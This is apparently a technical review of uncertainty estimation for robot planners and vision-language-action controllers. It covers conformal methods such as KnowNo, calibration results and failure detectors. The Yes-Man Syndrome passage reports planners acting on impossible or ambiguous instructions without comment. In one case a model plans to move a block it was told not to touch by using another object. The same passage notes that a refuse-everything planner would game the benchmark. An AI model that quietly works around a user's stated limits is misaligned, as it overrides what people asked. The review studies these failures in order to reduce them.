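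A cleaner test is to replace one layer's output with perfect information and see how much the result improves. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) did this with LeWorldModel, a small model that plans by predicting how its internal representation of an image will change. Without subgoals, the model pushed a T-shaped block to a target position at a medium distance in 52.7% of attempts. Adding a high-level planner that generated subgoals reduced this to 38.7%. With real intermediate states from recorded runs as the subgoals, the same low-level controller succeeded 73.3% of the time, which shows that the planner had been giving it bad subgoals.

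The cause was that the high-level planner's search found weaknesses in the prediction model. The planner looked for the sequence of subgoals whose predicted end point was closest to the goal. The sequences it chose had a lower predicted final error than real recorded sequences, but their first subgoals were about four times less accurate. A planner's own score may therefore be a poor measure of confidence. Keeping the search close to sequences from the training data, and following each sequence in order, raised success to 64.0%.

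Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test on their robot-arm system, but perfect subgoals raised success only from 81.5% to 84.2%. Their tasks had five or six fairly obvious steps, and the system divided them up wrongly in only 4.3% of episodes, so perfect subgoals had little to fix.

Improving a system does not always require replacing the layer where most failures appear. Manipulation errors were the largest group in Wang and colleagues' kitchen experiments, but the team left the VLA unchanged. They gave the planner guidance from demonstration videos and a visual memory, and added the check on standing position and the gripper correction. Success rose from 19% to 47%. On a real two-armed robot, the same additions raised successes from 5 to 13 out of 20 attempts.

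## Checking the plan before the robot moves

Planning errors caused only 17 of the 81 failures in Wang and colleagues' kitchen study, so checking the plan alone would not have prevented most of them. Checking at this stage still has little downside, because the robot hasn't touched anything yet and a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary question. When the check catches a real mistake, it prevents a mess that the robot might not be able to clean up.

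Most later work on such checks starts from KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023).

### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" is a poor guide to whether the step is right. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual words, so longer sentences score lower. Two ways of phrasing the same step also split the probability between them.

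KnowNo gets around this by turning the choice into a multiple-choice question. The planner first reads a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four different candidates for the next step. Ordinary code adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. The planner then has to answer with a single letter, and the probabilities it gives to A, B, C, D and E become the scores. (The shuffling helps because some models favour certain letters. GPT-3.5 leaned towards D and E, and away from A and B.)

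A conformal threshold then determines which letters stay in the prediction set. If only one step remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person a question such as "Should I use the plastic bowl or the metal bowl?" The person picks one, or supplies the missing step if the right answer is "not listed". If the right step isn't in the set, the person is supposed to halt the robot, and the trial counts as a failure.

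In a simulated task with vague quantities ("put a few blocks in the green bowl"), KnowNo asked for help in 79% of trials when it scored the letters labeling each option. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked every time.

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 examples per setting, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. An unlucky calibration set can leave a robot permanently below its target success rate, so they tightened the threshold until, with 99% probability over the draw of the 400 examples, the robot would meet its target. To guarantee 85% success this way, the designer has to calibrate for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%, which makes the robot ask more questions.

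### Covering a whole plan

When a robot sorts three items with a separate 75% guarantee at each step, the guarantee for the whole task is much weaker. If the steps are independent, all three prediction sets would contain the right answer only $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$ of the time. A designer could split the 25% error allowance equally among the steps and require about 92% at each, but this is usually too cautious because hard steps tend to occur in the same tasks.

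KnowNo instead treats a whole task as one calibration example. Its score is the lowest probability that the planner gave to the correct answer at any step:

$$\hat f(\bar x)_{\bar y} = \min_{t}\ \hat f(x^t)_{y^t}$$

Here $x^t$ is the situation at step $t$, $y^t$ is the correct choice at that step, and $\hat f$ is the planner's probability for that choice. The bars mark whole sequences. If the planner gave the correct choices probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.70, the task's score is the lowest of the three, 0.45.

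Suppose calibration on 400 such scores gives a cut-off of 0.30 for a 75% target. In a new task of the same kind, there is then at least a 75% chance that the lowest probability among the correct steps will be 0.30 or higher. Every correct step is in its prediction set exactly when that lowest probability meets the cut-off, so checking one step at a time gives the same coverage as checking the whole sequence at once. The robot can compare each option with 0.30 as it goes, without knowing in advance which step will be the hardest.

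Longer plans still make the robot ask more often, because a ten-step task has ten chances to produce a low score, which lowers the cut-off and makes the sets larger.

Many instructions have more than one right answer. If someone asks for a cola, either Coke or Pepsi will do. Calibration then uses whichever acceptable option the planner rated highest. The multi-step guarantee requires the person to pick that highest-ranked option too, rather than any acceptable one.

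### What the tests found

Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo on a mobile robot that did single-step tasks in an office kitchen and on a fixed arm that sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes. The prompt included only some of those tastes, so the planner often had to guess or ask. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a set level. They tuned this rule to match KnowNo's plan success in simulation, so the fair comparison between the two is how often each needed help.

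| Test and method | Target | Plan correct | Task completed | Trials with a question | Completed, given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 87% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% | 86% |
| Kitchen, no questions | – | 62% | 51% | 0% | 82% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| Sorting, simpler rule | – | 76% | 72% | 100% | 95% |
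| Sorting, no questions | – | 41% | 38% | 0% | 93% |

Plan success was just above the target in both tests, and also when the planner was swapped in tests that didn't run the robot. With GPT-3.5, plan success in the kitchen tasks was still 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%, as expected when conformal prediction is used with a worse planner.

Less impressively, the sorting robot asked for help at 58% of steps. At that rate, a three-step task would include at least one question about 93% of the time, close to the 92% in the table. However, these tasks were designed to be ambiguous. In simulation, with an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help in only 18% of trials when the instruction just used an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl.

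The last column is the plan-to-action gap. A task succeeds only if the plan is right and the controller carries it out, so

$$P(\text{controller succeeds} \mid \text{plan correct}) = \frac{P(\text{task succeeds})}{P(\text{plan correct})} = \frac{0.76}{0.87} \approx 0.87.$$

The kitchen robot met its 85% target for plans but missed it by nine points for tasks. Asking more questions would help only a little. Even with perfect plans, the robot would complete 87% of its tasks, which is consistent with the controller success rate of around 86% that Ren and colleagues report. To complete 85% of its tasks, it would need the right plan about 98% of the time. In the sorting test, the plan and task success rates were nearly equal because the arm fumbled only once in 50 trials. The team had put clear tape on items like the donut and the waffle so that the suction gripper could hold them.

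### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee applies to a planner that reads a correct description of the scene. In the sorting test, the object detector had trouble distinguishing some dark items, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the team didn't put those items in the same scene. For some of the hardest kitchen tasks, including the bowl and the microwave, they gave the robot the objects' positions and used scripted movements. This is a sensible way to study a planner on its own. But if a detector labels the metal bowl "grey plastic bowl", the scene description may list an extra plastic bowl, leading KnowNo to ask a question that the user can't make sense of, or it may list only one suitable bowl, so that KnowNo asks nothing.

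It also depends on honest, accurate answers, which the experiments assumed. At the kitchen's help rate, a person who answers 5% of questions wrongly could lower plan success by up to about three points, enough by itself to take the robot below its target.

The guarantee also doesn't require the robot to notice ambiguity. In one kitchen scenario, a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips were on the counter, and the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", although there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot asked nothing. That happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues point to a bias in the language model towards top drawers. A robot that guesses like this can meet an 85% target as long as its guesses match what most people in the calibration data wanted, but people with other habits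 will get more than their share of the errors. Calibration can penalise such guessing. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which uses conformal sets to steer a robot's learned controller, scores its calibration examples so that a set has to include every suitable option.

The remaining condition is the hardest to meet on a real robot. In the calibration sequences, every situation $x^t$ came about because the earlier steps had gone right, and the proof relies on this. If the prediction set contains the correct step, the robot takes that step, alone or with help, and arrives in the same kind of situation that the calibration sequences contained. The argument then repeats for the next step. The proof therefore assumes that whenever the robot chooses the right step, it also carries it out successfully.

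Suppose the robot is sorting an egg, a waffle and a tomato. It correctly chooses to put the egg on the blue plate, but drops it halfway. In every calibration sequence that started with this choice, the egg was on the plate when the second step began. Now the egg is on the table, and the planner's record may list it as done. The robot should pick the egg up again, but the planner might give that step a probability of 0.05, well below the threshold. None of the 400 examples include a dropped egg, so they contain no information about how often this happens. The robot keeps using the same threshold, but the 75% guarantee no longer covers the rest of the task.

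Execution failures hardly matter for the sorting arm, which fumbled once in 50 trials. But if a controller succeeded 87% of the time at each step, only 66% of three-step tasks would finish without a failure, and the other third would leave the conditions that the calibration covered. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, raises the same concern about sequential tasks in general, where it is less plausible that new cases are interchangeable with the calibration cases.

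A designer could restore the condition by recording the calibration sequences with the real controller, including any dropped eggs, and labelling the right command in each situation. The guarantee would then cover the robot's commands again, but only with that controller, so a software update to the arm would require another four hours of labelling. The guarantee still wouldn't cover whether the egg reaches the plate.

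### Separating bad vision from bad decisions

KnowNo produces one number for each option, and that number can be low because the instruction is vague, the scene is unclear or the planner is confused. Asking the user is a good response only when the instruction is vague. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2025) split the check in two so that each kind of doubt gets its own response. They tested it mainly on driving, with the vision-language model LLaVA as the planner.

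The perception check measures how far to trust the labels that the model gives to objects. To calibrate it, the team collected 542 images from a driving simulator, containing about 3,000 labelled objects. For each object, they recorded the shortfall, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true label. Suppose the model then sees a new object and gives "pedestrian" 0.80 and the runner-up label 0.15. The perception score is the share of calibration objects whose shortfall was below 0.85, which is one minus the runner-up's probability. (The team calls this an "uncertainty score", though a high score means low uncertainty.) If the score is under 0.7, the car delays planning and turns the camera, switches to another one, or waits a moment and takes a new picture.

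Bhatt and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on the probability that the label is right, but conformal prediction cannot guarantee that. Its guarantee holds on average over many images, for an error rate that the designer fixes beforehand, whereas this method calculates a separate error rate for each image after seeing it. The score is still a reasonable way to rank images from clear to doubtful, which is all the second look requires.

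The decision check asks whether the plan obeys a list of rules. There were ten for driving, written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. One of them is

$$\Box(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \text{wait}),$$

where the box means "always": whenever there is a pedestrian, wait. A program converts the written plan into a small graph with one state for each phrase, in order. A model checker, which is software that explores every path through such a graph, then reports whether the plan can ever break a rule and gives an example if it can.

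The computation needed for model checking grows exponentially with the number of basic facts in the rules, so the team ran the model checker offline, on plans for 400 calibration images, rather than on every plan before the car moves. On the road, the planner outputs "yes" or "no" for whether its own plan follows the rules. The system converts the probability of "yes" into a score, based on the planner's outputs for plans that the model checker found compliant during calibration. If the score is below 0.7, the car does not execute the plan.

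The second look helped vision more than planning. On 50 real driving scenes, it raised the average perception score from 0.84 to 0.94, but the average decision score only from 0.28 to 0.31. Fine-tuning the model on simulated scenes helped planning much more. It used only clear images and plans that had passed the model checker, and it raised the probability of following all the rules from 32% to 96%.

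The headline gains are smaller because they are measured against an earlier fine-tuning method that keeps the unclear images. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty and leaving those images out improved rule-following by up to 5% and reduced its variability by 40%. In the real-world results, the new method reached 95.9%, compared with 93.3% for the earlier one.

Four of the 50 plans from the fine-tuned model broke a rule, and all four had decision scores below 0.7, so the threshold would have stopped every one. Four cases are weak evidence that the check is reliable, because a check that catches only half of all bad plans would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The result also doesn't show how many good plans the threshold would block.

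Higher thresholds have a drawback here as well, because they trigger more second looks, and each look takes time that a car at a junction may not have. In simulation, raising both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7 increased rule-following from 86% to 96% and the average number of second looks from 0.3 to 1.2. Raising them further to 0.9 improved rule-following by only two more percentage points but increased the average to 3.6 looks.

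The team calibrated in a simulator and drove in the real world, a distribution shift that can void a conformal guarantee. They tested for it by plotting the model's confidence in simulated images against its confidence in real ones, and the two distributions were very similar. Every robotics team could run this test with little effort. But it used only objects that the model had labelled correctly, so it wouldn't reveal a new kind of mistake that occurs only on real streets.

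Neither score measures how well the controller carries out the plan. "Rule-following" here describes only the written plan, and a car with a perfect plan can still brake late. The scores also don't measure whether the plan matches what the user meant. In one test, the instruction was to turn right at the stop sign, but the junction had a traffic light and no stop sign. The fine-tuned model planned to wait for green and turn right. Bhatt and colleagues count this as a success because the plan satisfies all the rules, but the user may have meant the next junction.

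### Estimating whether the plan will work

*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, which tries to predict whether the robot will succeed at the task. After the planner produces a plan, a separate Llama model takes the instruction, the scene and the plan as input, and small networks use its internal activations to estimate three quantities.

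One is whether the instruction is ambiguous, $A_{\text{amb}}$, from 0 to 1. Another is the expected success rate of the plan, $p$, learned from records of which planned steps had worked. The third, $A_{\text{sim}}$, measures how unfamiliar the task is, despite its name. It comes from a technique called random network distillation. One network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to copy its outputs on known tasks. On a familiar task the copy is good. On a strange one the two disagree, because the second network has never practised there, and the size of the disagreement is the measure. Together they give the uncertainty

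$$U = 1 - (1 - 0.6\,A_{\text{amb}})\,p + 30\,A_{\text{sim}}.$$

A clear instruction with an expected success rate of 0.9 and an unfamiliarity of 0.002 has $U = 1 - 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.16$. If the same instruction were fully ambiguous, $U$ would be $1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.70$. The weights, 0.6 for ambiguity and 30 for unfamiliarity, come from a search on the kitchen tasks. $U$ isn't a probability, because it can exceed 1 on a very unfamiliar task.

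Yin and colleagues compared CURE with KnowNo on KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tasks. They first measured how well each method's confidence ranked the attempts, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match with the outcomes and 0 is no relation. CURE scored 0.454 in the kitchen and 0.635 on the tabletop, while KnowNo scored 0.336 and 0.302. They also measured how quickly overall success rises when a person takes over the most doubtful tasks first. On a scale where choosing tasks at random scores 0 and choosing with perfect foresight scores 1, CURE scored 0.534 in the kitchen and 0.732 on the tabletop, while KnowNo scored 0.395 and 0.351.

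The comparison somewhat overstates CURE's advantage. Unlike KnowNo, CURE had trained on outcomes from similar tasks. Yin and colleagues also had to reduce KnowNo's output to a single number, the probability of its top option, which left out the calibrated sets central to the method.

Much of the benefit in the kitchen came from a simple check for ambiguity. Yin and colleagues asked a language model which objects and locations could fit the instruction, and treated the instruction as ambiguous if the model named more than one. Combining this check with KnowNo's confidence raised the handover score from 0.395 to 0.501, most of the way to CURE's score. The unfamiliarity term added less, about 0.05 in the kitchen and 0.03 on the tabletop. It might matter more on new tasks, since these tests stayed within two familiar sets.

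CURE's ranking is better than KnowNo's, but it can't replace KnowNo's threshold because nobody has calibrated $U$ against success rates. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the networks need retraining for each new set of tasks. A team could get both the better ranking and a calibrated threshold by using $U$ as the score in a conformal method, but this would need more labelled attempts.

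### Planners that hide their probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, which the strongest planners often don't provide. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes all the current leading language models as black boxes, which return text without exposing their internals. CURE avoids the problem by having a separate open model read the finished plan. Other methods have to derive a confidence score from the text.

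The simplest check is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. These percentages tend to be too high, but they are still somewhat useful for ranking. In Yin and colleagues' kitchen tests, plain stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.221 with the outcomes, clearly worse than KnowNo's letter probabilities. In their tabletop tests, the correlation was 0.328, slightly better than KnowNo's.

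Most black-box methods sample answers to the same question many times and measure how much they vary. If a planner answers 20 times and chooses the plastic bowl 11 times, the metal bowl 8 times and something else once, the frequencies are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. These can replace probabilities in the conformal procedure. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) describes a finer version in which an answer also scores higher if it resembles the most common one. The guarantee still holds, because conformal prediction works with any score as long as the designer computes it the same way during calibration and use.

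Ren and colleagues had already tried something like this as a comparison method, using 20 prompts per decision, each with a different random selection of worked examples. It often did well, but it took 20 times as much computing, and in some scenarios the right step appeared in none of the 20 answers. A step with a frequency of zero can't enter the set unless every other option does too.

When answers are free-form, the software also has to decide which of them mean the same thing. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, explains that black-box methods use similarity of meaning for this, so that the guarantee covers what an answer means and not its exact wording. This suits a chatbot but needs care in a robot, because "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave" are nearly the same sentence. If the similarity measure groups them together,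 the answers will appear to agree strongly when the robot should have asked which bowl to use.

### Planners that never ask, and planners that always do

KnowNo's own tasks were short, with only a few objects in view. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *AmbiK*, with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. The instructions in each pair are almost identical, but one leaves something out. For example, "pour it into a ceramic mug" becomes "pour it into a mug" in a kitchen with several mugs. The researchers used *AmbiK* to test KnowNo, a variant of KnowNo that also considers whether each step is feasible, and a sampling method that needs no token probabilities.

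All of the methods did badly. Depending on the model, a method usually asked for help almost every time or almost never, and the prediction sets were about the same size whether the instruction was clear or vague. Simply having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better. The models were old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and small versions of Llama 2 and 3), so the exact results are weak evidence about today's planners.

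An overconfident planner can make a robot ask for help either never or nearly every time. Suppose the planner always gives its first choice a probability of 0.99, and the designer allows a 15% error rate. If the first choice is right in 90% of the calibration examples, the threshold keeps only that choice, and the robot never asks. If it is right in 80%, the threshold has to drop low enough to include options with a probability of 0.01 or less, and the robot asks nearly every time. The error-rate guarantee holds in both cases, but no threshold can separate clear instructions from vague ones, because the planner is equally confident about both.

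More recent planners have the same weakness when nobody prompts them to be careful. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on 1,250 images from robotics datasets, with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some instructions referred to objects that weren't there, some were physically impossible, and some were ambiguous. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back or asked for clarification 39.0% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built as a robot planner, did so 16.5% of the time.

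The models held back most often when the object was missing, in 41.3% of cases. When several objects fitted the description, as with the two bowls, they held back in 2.6%. GPT-5.4's most common error was to pick one of the candidates without comment. It did worse when allowed to reason for longer, perhaps because a model with more time to think finds more ways to make a doubtful instruction look feasible. For instance, if told not to touch a block, it might plan to move the block with another object.

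Adding a few lines to the prompt, with an explicit policy on when to hold back and an example of each kind of problem, raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.6%. So the models could recognise most of these problems, but by default they acted anyway. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The same prompt might make a planner hold back on ordinary requests, so a team would have to test it on those before using it.

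A planner's confusion is not good evidence that the user's instruction was vague. In *VagueBench*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened 1,303 household instructions without making them unclear to human judges. For instance, "Take the cup from the fridge" became "take the cup". The planners' success rate fell by about a fifth in relative terms, and they returned an empty plan about 1.5 times as often, though these were older models, such as GPT-4o. If there is only one cup and the robot asks "which cup?", the user has no further information to give it.

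People also don't want the robot to ask about everything an instruction leaves open. Ivanova and colleagues sort these gaps by what a considerate helper would do. The robot should ask which mug someone prefers, but it should work out that bread goes in the toaster. Safety questions fall in between, since people mind an obvious question less when a wrong guess could start a fire. KnowNo treats all these gaps alike. It counts the remaining options and ignores how serious a mistake would be, so it asks for help in the same way whether the choice is between two plates or between two bowls, one of them metal.

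### Questions, second thoughts and time

A question about the next step may also come too late or be too narrow. If someone says "clean this room", each step can be clear even though the robot and the user have quite different results in mind. *CLARA* (2026) begins before planning, with a short dialogue that turns the vague goal into a specific visual one by asking what result the user wants to see. This suits large, open-ended requests, but would be excessive for a simple one like "put the bowl in the microwave".

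A robot can resolve some uncertainty without asking a person. *CovNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot that searches a building for an object, and uses it to switch between a quick answer from the language model and slower deliberation. Deliberation helps when the model has the information but hasn't worked through it. It can't reveal which mug the user likes, and Yeke and colleagues' results suggest that it may make the model less likely to ask.

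A stronger model can also review what the controller is about to do, as GPT-6 Astra does for π0.5 in Galbot's design. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that these reviews improved performance substantially. Frequent reviews used a lot of tokens, and reviewing longer stretches of movement at once gave a better balance of token use and performance. Reviews also take time. In a prototype benchmark where the scene keeps changing while the model runs, Astra's observations were sometimes out of date before the resulting action began. If someone swaps two bowls during a review, the robot can carry out the approved plan on the wrong bowl.

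## Measuring the action model's own confidence

Even a correct plan can fail in the controller. When the controller is a VLA, a check can measure its confidence each time it predicts an action chunk, before the arm executes the chunk.

A check at this point can't detect a wrong subgoal, and it must be fast. If a new chunk of actions is due every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, there is time for a 50-millisecond measurement, but a 500-millisecond one would leave the arm waiting.

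### Confidence from action tokens

Some VLAs output actions the way a language model outputs words. OpenVLA represents each small movement as seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and gives every bin a probability, so each action comes with a measure of confidence.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the chosen bins:

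$$c_t = \frac{m_{t,1} + m_{t,2} + \dots + m_{t,D}}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of action dimensions (seven for OpenVLA), and $m_{t,d}$ is the probability of the bin chosen for dimension $d$ at time $t$. Zollo and Zemel then treat $c_t$ as the probability that the whole task will succeed. This is a big assumption because the model learned to predict a demonstrator's next movement, without learning which attempts worked. They acknowledge this and test how well $c_t$ matches the actual rate of success.

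Their main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort 500 attempts by confidence, divide them into 12 equal groups, and average the gap between each group's confidence and its success rate. If there were two groups, one with 0.90 confidence and a 0.80 success rate and the other with 0.70 confidence and a 0.65 success rate, the ECE would be (0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.075.

They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A lower score is better, and a model can lower it by giving successes more confidence than failures. The table shows OpenVLA's results on four sets of simulated LIBERO tasks, with confidence measured before the arm first moves.

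| LIBERO tasks | Success rate | ECE | ECE with rewordings | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| Long tasks (LIBERO-10) | 53.2% | 0.381 | – | 0.398 | 0.249 |

OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) looks acceptably low on the easier tasks. On the long tasks, its average confidence was about 0.9, but it failed nearly half the time.

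The last column shows the score for predicting the average success rate on every attempt, which is $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$. This constant prediction scores better than OpenVLA's own confidence in all four rows, and in the other 18 combinations of model and tasks that Zollo and Zemel tested. The comparison slightly favors the constant prediction, since nobody knows the success rate in advance. Still, miscalibration hurt the raw confidence's score more than any information about individual attempts helped it.

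Averaging a vision-language-action model's confidence over several rewordings of an instruction can improve its calibration. A language model writes 20 rewordings, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", but the robot still executes the action for the original wording. The averaging cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error by up to 40% but had little effect on that of the three other models.

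The other correction rescales each action dimension separately:

$$\tilde m_{t,d} = \sigma(\alpha_d\, m_{t,d} + \beta_d)$$

The new confidence is the average of these rescaled values. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and 100 attempts with known outcomes determine $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$. Separate scales make sense because the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. In some cases, using separate scales reduced the ECE by almost 20% compared with using one scale for all dimensions.

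When confidence is measured also matters. Calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or worsened. The gap in confidence between successes and failures was also widest at about the halfway point. After the robot has knocked over a wine bottle, the task may have failed, but the VLA can still assign high confidence to its next movement. Zollo and Zemel therefore suggest letting the arm approach an object and checking confidence just before contact. In one attempt, confidence fell sharply before the gripper touched a wine bottle, and the robot then knocked it over. The rule also flagged a grasp that succeeded. These examples illustrate the rule but don't test it, and all of the results come from simulation.

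### Combining readings over time and joints

A task lasting 15 seconds at 20 actions per second produces 300 confidence readings for each of the seven dimensions. Averaging them can hide low confidence at a critical moment.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, call this the averaging trap. They measure doubt by entropy,

$$H_{t,d} = -\sum_{v} p_{t,d}(v)\,\log p_{t,d}(v),$$

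where $p_{t,d}(v)$ is the probability of bin $v$. Entropy is 0 when one bin has all the probability and highest when all 256 bins are equally likely. Suppose a robot attempts a 300-step task with an entropy of 0.5, except for 20 steps around a bad grasp, when it rises to 3.0. The average is 0.67. Another attempt has a steady entropy of 0.7, with a harmless blip to 3.5 on one step, and succeeds. Its average is 0.71, so the successful attempt looks more doubtful.

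Taking the highest single reading doesn't help, because the harmless blip in the good attempt peaks at 3.5 and the bad grasp at only 3.0. Tang and colleagues instead average the readings over a sliding window and take the highest average. With a 70-step window, the bad grasp correctly scores higher than the good attempt, at 1.21 to 0.74.

Their tests with OpenVLA show the same pattern. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the long LIBERO tasks, the overall average scored 0.468 and the sliding window scored 0.699. The highest single reading scored lower than the overall average.

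Tang and colleagues then gave extra weight to moments when a movement reversed direction, as it does when an arm shakes, which raised the AUROC to 0.738. Finally, an automatic search over the settings, including a weight for each action dimension, raised it to 0.838. The gripper received the highest possible weight in all four sets of tasks, and vertical movement did in two. These weights are consistent with failures during grasping or lifting. With equal weights, a gripper probability of 0.50 alongside six others at 0.98 gives an average confidence of 0.91, which hides the uncertainty about the gripper.

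The evidence for the explanation about shaking is weaker. In two of the four sets, the search gave reversals less weight than smooth movement. Settings tuned on one set transferred to the others, but AUROC on the long tasks fell from 0.838 to 0.715. A 70-step window covers 3.5 seconds, so an alarm may come after a badly held bowl has hit the floor.

The combination can also be learned. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trains a small predictor to estimate the chance of eventual success from the action probabilities so far. It uses a reinforcement learning technique that trains each estimate to match the one a step later, and only the last estimate to match the actual outcome. This makes training less noisy than matching every estimate to a distant outcome.

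With this training, action probabilities alone matched or beat SAFE, an earlier detector that uses the VLA's internal activations. Researchers had previously concluded that these probabilities weren't enough to predict success, but much of the problem seems to have been how they combined them. Like other detectors trained on failed rollouts, the predictor needs attempts labelled as successes or failures.

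### Disagreement between flow-matching models

Many newer VLAs, including π0.5, have no bins to read. They use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and moves them in about ten small steps to form an action chunk. At each step, a network outputs a velocity, which is how fast and in what direction to move the numbers. The network's velocities for all possible inputs make up its velocity field.

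A simple way to measure the model's uncertainty is to generate several action chunks from different random starts and see how much they vary. But demonstrators may have picked up the same bowl in several ways, so a well-trained model's chunks should vary too. This variation isn't epistemic uncertainty, so more data won't remove it.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare two models instead. They fine-tune one pretrained VLA twice on the same data in a different random order. Where the data are plentiful, the two versions should agree. For one random start, the disagreement is

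$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\left\lVert v^{(1)}_{s_\ell}(x_{s_\ell}) - v^{(2)}_{s_\ell}(x_{s_\ell})\right\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $x_{s_\ell}$ is the partly formed chunk, $v^{(1)}$ and $v^{(2)}$ are the two velocity fields, and $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished). They average this over several random starts and over both models' paths. The weight is 1 halfway through and 9 at $s = 0.9$, so disagreement about a nearly finished action counts most. Römer and colleagues prove that, for exact velocity fields and infinitely small steps, this equals a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If both models have learned the same range of grasps, the score is therefore zero however wide the range is.

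Averaged over two simulated settings and a real robot, the method had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The method did not flag 81% of successes, which implies that it flagged about 63% of failures.

On the real robot, the standard version reached a balanced accuracy of 73% and added 89 milliseconds to each prediction, increasing the VLA's prediction time by about half. A stripped-down version added 32 milliseconds and reached 70%. Using four models reached 78% but added 251 milliseconds, which is hard to fit into a loop that needs a new chunk every 300 milliseconds. It also requires training and storing the extra models.

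Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the second round of training by adding random noise to the weights of one model:

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\top}$$

$W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to it, and here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow random matrices, which need far fewer random numbers than a full matrix. The original model and four altered versions each predict a chunk of actions from the same random start, and the score is the variance between their actions. If the training data determine what to do, small changes to the weights shouldn't change the actions much.

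In simulated tests with moved objects, new surroundings and altered appearances, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling five chunks from the unaltered model. It needs four extra predictions each time, but a single altered version of the model scored 0.852.

The method needs no training, but its noise strength has to be tuned. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har found the real-arm value using 30 attempts, 10 of which failed. In the final real-arm test, which used a black cup instead of the green one from training, a simple detector of unfamiliar inputs outperformed the method, with an AUROC of 0.948 against 0.862.

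### Measuring how well the data cover a state

If two models disagree because the training data are thin, it may be simpler to measure how thin they are. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, attach a small calculation, or head, to a finished VLA. It compares the model's internal representation of the current scene with its representations of scenes from the demonstrations:

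$$u = 1 - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}$$

The list $\mathbf{k}$ contains the similarity of the current scene to each demonstration scene, from 1 for identical scenes to nearly 0 for very different ones. $K$ contains the similarities between the demonstration scenes themselves, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With a single demonstration scene of similarity $k$, the formula reduces to roughly $1 - k^2$, so a similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of about 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives about 0.99.

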